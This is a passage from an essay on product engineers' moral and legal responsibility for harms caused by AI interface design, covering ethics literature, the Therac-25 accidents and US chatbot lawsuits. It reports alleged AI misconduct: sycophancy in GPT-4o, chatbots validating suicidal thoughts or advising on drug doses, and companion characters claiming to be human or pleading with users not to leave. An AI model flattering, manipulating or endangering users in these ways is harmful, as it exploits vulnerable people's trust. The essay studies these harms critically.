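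Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and must have been free to act differently. An earlier version of the entry warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability. It also describes authors who prefer to start from the duties that come with a role instead of from blame and punishment. This sense of responsibility is more useful to someone about to release a feature, because such duties exist before anything goes wrong.

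### The argument

The case for giving product engineers such a duty has four premises:

1. Interface choices change how much harm a model's output does, even when the model stays the same.
2. Product engineers make or influence many of those choices.
3. They can foresee some of the harm.
4. Safer options exist at reasonable cost.

The conclusion is that product engineers have a share of the duty to prevent that harm.

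This also requires the moral principle that people should prevent serious harm their own work would contribute to when they can foresee it and avoid it without undue burden. Few people would dispute that this applies to an engineer who designs bridges. The Code of Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, sets a similar standard for everyone in computing, which includes repairing or reducing harm they didn't intend. But most programmers don't need a licence and many never join the ACM, so the Code is better evidence of what the profession expects than of what morality requires.

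The word "share" can wrongly suggest that one person's responsibility shrinks as others join in. *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, 1999) argues that it doesn't in simple cases of persuasion: if Brian persuades Fannie to murder Jeff, both are responsible for the murder, and Fannie's guilt doesn't reduce Brian's. That seems right for two people who both want Jeff dead, but it is less convincing for 40 employees who each contributed a little to an outcome that nobody wanted. Most people would blame each of those employees less than they blame Brian.

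### Whether the interface makes a difference

The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the screen while keeping the answer or the proposed action the same. Kim and colleagues varied the explanations and sources, and Hossain and colleagues varied the approval screens. In both studies, the display changed how many mistakes people let through.

The evidence for other features is much weaker. The four-week ChatGPT trial found no significant effect of giving the model an engaging voice, and a blanket warning can prevent one kind of mistake while causing another. The premise is therefore true of particular tested features. It does not justify holding engineers responsible for every effect of a chatbot just because the chatbot has an interface.

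Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a broader claim in *AI safety is not a model property*, that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model. People might cite this to support the view that product engineers share responsibility. The paper gives the example of a phishing email that tells someone about an urgent deadline and asks them to click on a link. The email's text can be identical to an honest one's, because the malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Email scanners are one example of a defence outside the model.

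That argument concerns people who misuse a model. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice from the scope of their essay, and say it makes sense to study models to understand that problem. They also accept exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which a model should refuse to produce whatever the context. So their essay can't establish that the pharmacy customer's problem lies in the app.

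A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that it takes skill to tell which. In the pharmacy app, the model's trainers would then be mainly responsible for invented drug interactions, and the people who built the fold would be responsible for the hidden warning.

### Whether engineers make the choices

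Product engineers usually write the system prompt and the display code, but managers more often set the defaults. An engineer may therefore have full control over one feature and almost none over another.

Engineers also influence decisions they have no formal authority to make. Suppose a manager asks how long it would take to add a preview screen before a chat becomes public. The company will probably build it if the engineer says two days, but probably won't if she says three weeks because she finds the job dull. Her estimate largely determines the outcome.

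Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander compare a programmer hired to write persuasive software with an artist hired to paint a billboard. They hold the programmer more accountable, because a billboard looks the same to everyone, while a program responds to the person using it and can change its methods. Their argument is about software whose creators set out to persuade, so it applies directly to a companion app that pleads with people not to leave, but only by analogy to a page layout that misleads people unintentionally.

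Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, argues that technologies shape what people perceive and do even when their designers had only a practical function in mind. A speed bump, for example, makes drivers slow down because it could damage their cars. He describes engineers as doing "ethics by other means", usually without noticing, because ethics is about how to act and products influence how people act.

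But Verbeek also explains why designers don't fully control a product's influence. It depends partly on how people use the product and partly on effects that nobody planned. The telephone, for example, began as an aid for people who were hard of hearing. Revolving doors kept out draughts as intended, but they also kept out people in wheelchairs. Verbeek therefore holds designers responsible for trying to anticipate a product's influence, although they will sometimes fail. This standard is more realistic than requiring them to predict that influence correctly.

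### What engineers can foresee

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander assess a designer by whether the outcome was intended, whether it was reasonably predictable, and whether it was ethical:

| Outcome | If ethical | If unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Praiseworthy | Responsible and at fault |
| Unintended but reasonably predictable | Not responsible | Responsible and at fault |
| Unintended and not reasonably predictable | Not responsible | Not responsible |

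Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander give an example of an unpredictable outcome in which a person persuades a stranger to eat more fruit, and the stranger dies from a severe allergy to kumquats. They wouldn't hold the persuader responsible, because the allergy is rare, but they would if it were common.

Software complicates this example because one product can persuade a million strangers. Suppose one person in 100,000 has the allergy, and an app persuades 1,000,000 people to eat a kumquat. The chance that at least one of them has the allergy is:

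$$1-(1-0.00001)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-10} \approx 99.995\%$$

The expected number is ten. The reaction is unpredictable for any particular user but almost certain to happen to someone. An engineer at a large company therefore can't call a harm unforeseeable just because it is rare. But if rare harms always counted as predictable at this scale, every popular product would be at fault according to the table, including ones that save far more people than they hurt. Fault also has to depend on whether the team could reasonably have prevented the harm, such as by adding a line about allergies.

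What people can foresee also changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he expected. It was debatable whether he had been negligent, because such programs were new, but nobody would accept that excuse today. Similarly, a team that trained a model on thumbs-up clicks in 2023 might have been surprised when it began flattering users, but that surprise would be much harder to excuse now that OpenAI has published its account of the GPT-4o release.

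Some effects are still hard to predict. Trials have produced conflicting results on whether companion chatbots make people lonelier, so engineers can't be expected to know in advance whether theirs will. Their duty in such cases is mainly to monitor for the effect and respond if it appears.

### What counts as a reasonable cost

The earlier estimate for approval screens allows a rough calculation. For every 1,000 requests, the fullest screen would stop about three more unsafe actions than the short description, at the price of about 58 wrongly refused requests and five hours of people's time. Suppose each wrongly refused request costs £2 and an hour of someone's time costs £20. If $D$ is the damage from an unsafe action, the fuller screen is worth having when:

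$$3D > 58 \times £2 + 5 \times £20 = £216$$

That gives a threshold of £72. An agent that sends customers' records to suppliers could easily exceed it, while one that renames photographs probably wouldn't. An engineer could therefore have a duty to build the screen for one product and good reason to leave it out of another.

Costs to the company are harder to assess. A companion app that stops pleading with people who say goodbye loses about a minute of their time per farewell, but it had no fair claim to that minute. Removing warm characters altogether would also reduce usage, but it would take away something many users value. An engineer can reasonably discount revenue that depends on manipulating people, but not all lost revenue does.

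A team may also not know whether a safer option exists until it has tested one. Before Kim and colleagues' experiment, for example, explanations might have seemed just as helpful as sources. So a team that never looked for an alternative can't use the premise as an excuse.

### The Therac-25 accidents

Engineers dealt with a similar case in the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths.

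Part of the problem was that the interface showed operators many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. One operator testified that she had become used to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she tended to ignore them and so failed to notice when the machine was about to overdose a patient. Developers who click through an agent's approval prompts every few seconds are learning to ignore warnings in the same way.

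But better messages wouldn't have made the machine safe. It could produce a very powerful beam, and a rotating turntable had to move the right equipment into place to spread and control the beam. Manufacturers had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to stop such a machine from firing with the turntable in the wrong position. BTW Media reports that the Therac-25 replaced many of these interlocks with software checks. The software contained errors, and patients had lost a layer of protection that didn't depend on it.

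Other faults lay in the organisations around the machine, including inadequate testing and exaggerated claims about reliability. The Online Ethics Center adds unreasonably low estimates of the risk and the manufacturer's poor response to complaints. The teaching case *Therac-25*, from the Computing Cases collection, also mentions an unplugged television camera, which kept the operator from seeing that a patient was in trouble, and accidents that nobody reported, so they did not help prevent later ones. The case treats safety as a property of the whole technical and social system.

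Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, whose 1993 analysis is the standard account, found it hard to blame a single person. Any one person's mistake might not have been fatal without the others. That limits how much blame belongs to whoever wrote the error messages, but clearer messages might also have saved a patient despite the other faults. The accidents therefore support the view that engineers have a duty to improve their own part of a system, but they count against treating the interface as the whole explanation.

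Code that blocks every deletion by an AI agent until a person approves it works like an interlock, because it doesn't rely on the model behaving well. A team that removes such a block because the latest model seems reliable is repeating the manufacturer's mistake of removing the interlocks.

The comparison is imperfect because investigators could connect an overdose to a particular machine on a particular day, which is rarely possible when someone becomes slightly lonelier over a month. Regulators also acted, rather than leaving the remedy to engineers' consciences. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment after the accidents.

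### When many people contributed

The Therac-25 is a standard example of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Nissenbaum's 1996 essay lists this problem as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are accepting bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it. Saying "the model hallucinated" combines two of them, since it treats the error as unavoidable and blames the software.

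*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* argues that the excuse about bugs has become more plausible since 1996, because errors are part of how statistical models work. Its example is a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. When the system misses a tumour, its developers can say that they expected some errors. But that expectation undermines the excuse for a product team, because a team that expects 6% of results to be wrong can foresee harm to the people who receive them. It therefore has a reason to design the screen with those people in mind.

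Nissenbaum describes "many hands" at four levels: no single person in a company makes all the decisions about a product, separate groups of engineers build its parts, and those parts depend on other software and on hardware. AI adds another level, because many people at a different company built the model inside the product.

All this makes it harder to assign blame after an accident, but it doesn't reduce anyone's duty to speak up beforehand. Sharing the work makes that duty more important. Suppose five people work on the pharmacy app, and each has an independent 60% chance of noticing that the fold hides warnings. If everyone who notices reports it, the chance that no report reaches the manager is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. If each person assumes that a colleague will report it, and so reports only one in five of the problems they notice, that chance rises to $(1-0.12)^5$, or about 53%.

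Real colleagues aren't independent. They talk to each other, and they may all miss a problem for the same reason, so 1% is too optimistic. The comparison still shows how a team of observant people can fail to pass on something that most of them know.

### Employees who can't decide

Junior engineers who can't stop a release are generally less to blame for its effects, since people are less to blame for outcomes they weren't free to change. But even they can usually tell someone about a problem, and they have a duty to do so because managers can't act on a test result that only the engineer has seen.

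Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander write that programmers should never be "mercenaries" who do any work for hire without sharing responsibility for it. But an engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on her job risks far more by objecting than a senior colleague with savings does, so it can be reasonable to expect less of her.

Speaking up may also achieve nothing. OpenAI staff reportedly discussed GPT-4o's sycophancy, but the company released the model anyway. Those who raised the problem did what their role required, and responsibility for the decision moved to the people who heard the warning and could have acted on it.

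Some engineers, however, see only their own module. The programmer who builds the fold may test it with placeholder text and never read a medical answer. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that many didn't see the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as theirs to answer, often because they thought someone earlier or later in the supply chain should do it. The study is too small to show how common this attitude is, but modular work makes it easy to adopt.

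Engineers are excused for missing an effect if they had no practical way to see the rest of the product. The excuse is weaker if they could have found the problem by asking a simple question, such as "What is the worst thing that could end up below the fold?" If a company deliberately keeps its engineers from seeing the finished product, whoever arranged the work that way bears more of the responsibility.

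### Whether the model developer should fix it

When a fault is in the model, its developer can correct it once and improve every product that uses the model, whereas a hundred product teams might each have to build their own workaround. This is a good reason to put most of the duty on the developer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* adds that a developer who doesn't specify what a model is for may bear at least part of the blame for harm in a particular use.

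The model's developer doesn't know that one pharmacy app hides everything after the third sentence of a response. The developer could train the model to put warnings first, but that would affect every other product too. The pharmacy's engineers could change the app in a day so that it always shows warnings.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "least cost avoider" principle, which puts the burden on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. They were discussing companies that host models and could monitor misuse, but the principle works well here too. By that standard, the product team should fix the fold, and the developer should fix a model that flatters everyone. If the developer is slow to act, the product team still has to decide whether to restrict the feature, switch models or delay the release, because a fault that someone else should fix can still harm customers.

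Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people believe safety is a property of the model partly because this would make accountability simple, with companies liable only if the model's guarantees failed. A model developer might find it equally convenient to say that safety depends on how others deploy its model. Narayanan and Kapoor still argue that developers should morally bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from beneficial ones.

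### Users' freedom to choose

If a product team has a duty to protect people, it may end up making their choices for them. Verbeek describes an earlier dispute over this problem in the Netherlands. The philosopher Hans Achterhuis proposed building morality into objects, such as a water-saving shower head or a turnstile that admits only passengers with tickets. Critics replied that this would reduce human freedom and dignity, and that engineers would be settling questions that belong to democratic politics.

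Verbeek answers that laws restrict freedom too, and few people consider the ban on murder an attack on their dignity. Products also influence people whether or not anyone thinks about it, so ignoring that influence leaves it entirely to designers. He accepts that this doesn't remove the worry about technocracy, so he proposes bringing users, pressure groups and companies into the design process.

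His first reply is weaker than it might seem. A law is public and people can campaign against it, while an app's users may not know that a default exists or has changed. And that every design influences people doesn't justify any particular influence. A better test is what a safeguard takes away from users. Putting a drug warning where customers can see it without scrolling informs them and leaves the decision to them. But withholding advice until they ring a pharmacist takes away something they wanted, so it needs a much stronger reason.

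People also need a fair chance to use their freedom. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes Patriot missile system operators who had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, inadequate training, and displays that were confusing and often wrong. It would be strange to say that the designers respected those operators' freedom by giving them a veto.

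Users can still bear some responsibility. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander compare persuasive software to a slot machine. They hold the machine's creators and purchasers responsible for how it works, and say that gamblers share responsibility with them for the choice to gamble. An adult who reads a clear warning and ignores it is in a similar position to the gambler.

### Pressure from competitors

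A company may say that if it adds friction, its customers will move to a rival that doesn't. Sometimes that is true, and the users may then be worse off, because the rival may have no safeguards. A team can weigh this against the safer design if it has some evidence. The safer design may not always be worse for business, since manipulative replies to goodbyes also made people more inclined to quit the app.

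"Someone else would do it anyway" is a poor excuse even when it is true. A pickpocket can't defend himself by pointing out that the street is full of other thieves. Competitive pressure better supports the conclusion that individual engineers can't fix the problem alone. If restraint does lose customers, the companies need a rule that applies to all of them, and engineers can support one without expecting their own employer to show restraint before its competitors do.

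### Three engineers

Three invented engineers at the pharmacy chain show how much depends on what each person knew and did.

Leah builds a list of the customer's medicines that stays on the screen beside the chat. A pharmacist approves the design, and it works in tests with customers, including people who use large type. Months later, a phone update changes how large type works and hides the last medicine on the list. One customer takes two drugs she shouldn't combine. Leah's code contributed to the harm, but she had no warning and had taken sensible precautions, so she doesn't deserve blame. Once the first report arrives, she has a duty to help repair the list, and she would deserve blame if she ignored the report.

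Tom tests the fold with 20 customers, and 12 of them never tap "Show more" on an answer with a serious warning underneath. The release is on Thursday and nobody has asked about the test, so he doesn't mention the result. He meets all three conditions for moral responsibility, because his work contributes to the harm, he knows about the risk, and he could have reported it by email. He might point out that 20 people is a small sample, but that is a reason to run a larger test. He might also say that his manager would probably have released the feature anyway, but nobody can check that guess because he didn't report the result.

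Farida sees the same result. She reports it to her manager and proposes exempting warnings from the fold, which would take a day. He refuses because he wants every answer to fit on one screen. She did what her role allowed, and her manager bears most of the blame for what follows.

Farida's duty hasn't ended, however. She can ask the manager's superior to look at the result and suggest tracking how many people open the warnings after release. How far she should go depends on what the fold hides. If it hides a reminder to take tablets with water, she can accept the decision and keep working, but if it hides a warning about a potentially fatal combination and nobody will listen, continuing to build the feature becomes hard to defend.

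Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's table works well for the first two cases. By its criteria, Leah is not responsible, and Tom is responsible and at fault. But Farida gets the same verdict as Tom, because the harm was unintended, predictable and bad in both cases. Using the table means assuming that a single designer both knows about the risk and makes the decision. In a company those are often different people, so to judge fairly we also have to consider what each person had the power to do.

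### What the duty asks in practice

Engineers need to test first, because they can't warn anyone about a problem they haven't seen. Testers should resemble the customers and see real answers from the model, including bad ones. A small test is enough to find common problems. If 20% of users misread a screen, there is a better than 90% chance that at least one of 11 testers will misread it. For a problem that affects 1% of users, the same chance of finding it would take about 230 testers.

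Verbeek suggests adding people to the discussion who wouldn't normally be included. He builds on constructive technology assessment, a method in which designers, users, companies and pressure groups discuss a product while it can still change. He thinks these discussions tend to overlook how the product itself influences behaviour unless someone explicitly puts that on the agenda. For the pharmacy app, the team might ask a patients' group what people will stop doing once they have it, and the group could answer that they will stop reading the leaflet. A weekly meeting of this kind would be excessive for a change to a button, but it seems reasonable for a feature that gives medical advice.

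Engineers should also write down what they find and pass it to someone who can act on it. A useful record can be half a page long and covers what happened in the test, how serious it could be, what a safer version would require, and who decided what to do. It protects an engineer who objected, helps the next team avoid the same mistake, and makes a manager think more carefully before saying no.

If a manager ignores a serious warning, the next step is to tell someone more senior or a safety team. The ACM Code says that it may be necessary to blow the whistle if leaders don't deal with a risk, but it also cautions that careless reporting can itself do harm. An engineer who goes public over a minor design dispute may make colleagues less willing to listen when the problem is serious.

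Testing won't catch every harm, so the team needs a way to switch a feature off. Engineers often use a feature flag, a setting on the company's server that can disable part of an app without customers having to install an update. The team should test the switch before release and know who may use it outside working hours. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's article recommends that the designers of an electronic doll that teaches teenagers about parenthood consider an emergency off switch, because the doll might cry all night before an important exam. A switch can't undo the effects of answers that people have already acted on, and turning off a companion character suddenly may distress its users.

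Refusing to do the work is the last resort. It makes most sense when the likely harm is grave, warnings have failed, and the engineer's own work would contribute directly to the harm. A colleague may build the feature instead, so a refusal may not protect anybody, but a manager may still have to explain the job to a second person, who may also object. An engineer who refuses can lose their livelihood, so it would be unreasonable to demand a refusal over an ordinary disagreement about design.

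### What managers have to provide

None of this works if a company schedules no time for testing or punishes people who delay a release. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and sometimes impose sanctions.

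Inside a company, the actor might be the manager who wants to release a feature, and the forum might be a small group that must approve it. Farida's test result would go to that group, and her manager would have to respond to it. The arrangement fails if the group reports to the same manager, or if its members' bonuses depend on the release date. Engineers also need access to users' complaints, the authority to delay a release briefly while someone senior looks at the evidence, and protection from retaliation if their concern turns out to be mistaken.

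There is little public evidence that AI companies give product staff this kind of authority. OpenAI's promise to block releases over behavioural problems doesn't show that a product engineer could trigger a block or that a manager couldn't overrule it. OpenAI employees' accounts of the GPT-4o release suggest that staff could raise concerns but couldn't get the company to act on them. Those accounts concern one decision at one company, and other companies may have better procedures that outsiders can't see. A company could make its procedures easier to judge by publishing how many releases its staff objected to in a year and how many of those it delayed.

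## How courts and statutes treat interface design

A company whose managers overrule their staff may still have to answer to a court. Suppose the pharmacy chain also operates in California, where a customer takes ibuprofen for weeks without seeing the warning below the fold and has a stroke. Her lawyer would probably make three claims:

- **Design defect:** a flaw in the app's design made it unreasonably dangerous. The fold hid the warning, and a safer layout was available.
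- **Failure to warn:** the chain didn't tell customers about a danger it knew of or should have known of, such as that the shortened answers can leave out drug interactions.
- **Negligence:** the chain didn't take reasonable care. Tom's unreported test of the fold would be important evidence here.

Design defect is usually a strict liability claim, so the customer would have to prove that the app was defective but not that anyone had been careless. Strict liability covers only products, while negligence also covers services but requires proof of carelessness. Failure to warn can be claimed under either theory. Edelson PC's complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) makes both kinds of failure-to-warn claim on behalf of a woman who says her former partner used ChatGPT while stalking her.

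US lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the chance of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ the size of that harm. If keeping warnings above the fold costs $3,000, and it would remove a 1% chance of a $2 million injury, then $P \times L$ is $20,000 and the chain should have done it. Courts rarely have such neat numbers, but an internal test gives them something close to $P$.

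### Why plaintiffs attack the design

A lawsuit over what a chatbot says faces two defences that a lawsuit over its interface may avoid. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It protects a social network from liability for most of its users' posts. It fits chatbots less well because the company's own model writes the replies, and Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts that it will play a smaller part in AI cases.

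The other defence is the First Amendment, which protects speech and people's right to receive it. Courts have repeatedly refused to hold the makers of films, games and books liable for violence that their ideas allegedly inspired.

A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor, and on 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Mondaq reports that the judge found substantial evidence that the plaintiff was "harmed by the design features of Instagram, regardless of any of the content". The judge had told jurors not to base liability on anything Section 230 protects, and found that the First Amendment didn't bar liability for design features either. Meta expects an appeal court to reverse the ruling.

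Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot. One useful test is whether a complaint would still make sense if the chatbot had written something else. A complaint about a typing indicator would, because blinking dots suggest a person whatever text follows, but a complaint about one sentence encouraging suicide would not. Sycophancy falls in between, since training decisions produce it but users encounter it only as words.

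### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. The lawsuit led to the most detailed ruling so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), in which Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided which claims could continue. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order contains no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

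The complaint lists several features of the interface. Characters displayed an ellipsis as if typing, stuttered, wrote "Uhm", and often insisted that they were real people. Some had labels such as "Therapist". The app didn't check users' ages and gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content.

Judge Conway held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", as opposed to ideas or expressions within it. She relied partly on a Florida case in which the court treated the Lyft driver's app as a product after a pedestrian blamed a crash on its distracting design. Summaries differ on whether she settled that such an app is a product. The order is more definite than Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which is written from a defence lawyer's point of view and describes the question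 as still open.

She answered the question, but only for some claims. She was one trial judge applying Florida law before anyone had presented evidence, and other courts don't have to follow her.

Sewell may have come to harm through conversations, she wrote, but the alleged design defects made those conversations possible. The difficulty with this reasoning is that it would, if read broadly, let plaintiffs turn most complaints about content into complaints about design, because almost any harmful message reaches its reader through some design feature. A narrower reading would require them to show that a particular defect, such as the missing age check, contributed to the harm.

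Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company had compared its characters with those in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech, but hadn't explained why the similarity mattered. The company could still make a better argument later.

Critics thought she should have accepted the defence. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from a conservative think tank, calls the ruling a mistake. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech group FIRE stresses that people use AI to communicate, find information and create knowledge. This concern is serious, because if a model's answers had no protection at all, a state might be able to punish a company for the political opinions in them. But protection for the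 answers wouldn't necessarily extend to the lack of an age check.

Conway also let the claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices proceed, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases would end. The parties later settled before the court had ruled on the merits, so this case can't show whether he was right.

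### *Raine* and the coordinated California cases

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide at 16. His parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. The law firm Anderson Kill summarises their complaint as alleging that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him technical information about methods.

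In their complaint, the parents blame a combination of ChatGPT's features: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like empathy, flattery, replies that invited their son to keep talking, and availability at any hour. They also argue that ChatGPT should have ended the conversations. No court has ruled on these allegations.

In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. If the number of referrals is right, it shows that repeated referrals may achieve little when the conversation otherwise continues. It would also make it harder to claim that OpenAI gave no warning.

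In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped Raine's case with other lawsuits from across California as proceeding JCCP 5431. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' motion, which covered eight of the lawsuits. Five of these concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Only two involve minors, so age checks alone wouldn't address most of the complaints.

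Four of the eight also claim negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as carelessness. The law here is California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. "Deliberately" will be hard to apply to a company whose model wrote the words.

Coordination puts the cases before one judge for the preliminary stages but does not decide who should win. More families have sued since then. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced three more San Francisco lawsuits on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families on 1 December as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

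Another lawsuit is closer to the pharmacy example. Sam Nelson died at 19 after combining Xanax, alcohol and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. His parents allege that ChatGPT advised him on doses in language that mimicked a doctor's, and that its memory of his drug use made the recommendations more personal. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the conversations took place on a version that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is "not a substitute for medical or mental health care".

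The other recent rulings against OpenAI are procedural. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal lawsuit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide continue alongside a state lawsuit over his killing of his mother. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge considered the two sets of allegations different enough for both to proceed. In the stalking case, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account. Neither judge decided whether ChatGPT was defective.

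### Lawsuits by states

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, also named Altman as a defendant. Mondaq's article on social media litigation describes the case as one of product liability and failure to warn, the same theories the families use.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to the Reuters story in Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and misled the public about its safety. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Arizona's attorney general alleges "manipulative design tactics" and says ChatGPT's trained tendency to agree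 overwhelms its safeguards.

These lawsuits rely mainly on consumer protection law (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). That may make them easier to win than a family's case. To show that a company deceived consumers, a state generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death. The states also claim that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, which is harder to prove because they must connect ChatGPT to a threat to public health.

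A state can also ask a judge to order changes to ChatGPT, which would affect every user in that state. Nebraska's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Some of the requests have little to do with the interface, such as a ban on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values.

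Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. A spokesperson said that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving.

| Case | Defendants | Design features the plaintiffs blame | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Character Technologies, its founders, Google | Typing dots, human mannerisms, claims to be real, no age check, no reporting tool, no filter for indecent content | Most claims survived, then a settlement |
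| Raine | OpenAI, Altman, unnamed employees and investors | Memory, simulated empathy, flattery, invitations to continue, constant availability | No merits ruling reported |
| Nelson's parents | OpenAI, Altman | Memory of drug use, a doctor's tone | No merits ruling reported |
| Florida | OpenAI, Altman | Unsafe design and missing warnings | No merits ruling reported |
| Eight states | OpenAI | Agreeable and engaging replies, "manipulative design tactics" | No merits ruling reported |

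### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product. Its court filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The company repeated the argument in October, when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

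OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product has some merit. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers and writes a new answer for each person, much as an adviser would. In 2023, a California judge called Facebook more like a service, but left open whether individual features might be products. A federal judge examined social media platforms feature by feature the same year. The pharmacy app's fold works the same way for everyone, so it is more like a mass-produced part than advice. Even if OpenAI wins this argument, plaintiffs could still sue for negligence.

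In the FSU shooting cases, OpenAI says that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, that it had no duty to warn anyone, and that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Families have since amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

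In lawsuits over a shooting in Canada, OpenAI argues that courts shouldn't hold it to a psychotherapist's duty to report credible threats (Field (2026), *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A therapist knows each patient, while a chatbot company would have to depend on automatic detection, which produces many false alarms. These cases mostly concern monitoring, so we can learn little from them about layout or labels.

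Causation may be the strongest defence in the suicide cases. A plaintiff in a civil case must usually show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. If a product raises the rate of a harm from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the chance that it caused a randomly chosen case is roughly:

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

The chance that a product caused a given person's symptoms exceeds one half only if the product more than doubles the rate of those symptoms. In the earlier example, a new model raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.10%. Among 100,000 users, 100 would show these signs, 30 of them because of the new model. Each of the 100 would therefore have a 30% chance of having been harmed by the model, and all of them would lose in court if they relied on the statistics alone.

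Chat logs can change this because they may show what the model wrote and how the person responded. A log in which someone sets aside a plan and then returns to it after the model replies is much better evidence than an average, though it still can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. The formula also ignores cases in which the product made a harm happen earlier or made it worse.

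US law may offer no remedy for the milder harms of long conversations. Mondaq's article for defendants describes a gambling case, *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal court dismissed claims about addictive design because New York law requires a physical injury. Someone who became slightly lonelier over a month would also have no physical injury to show.

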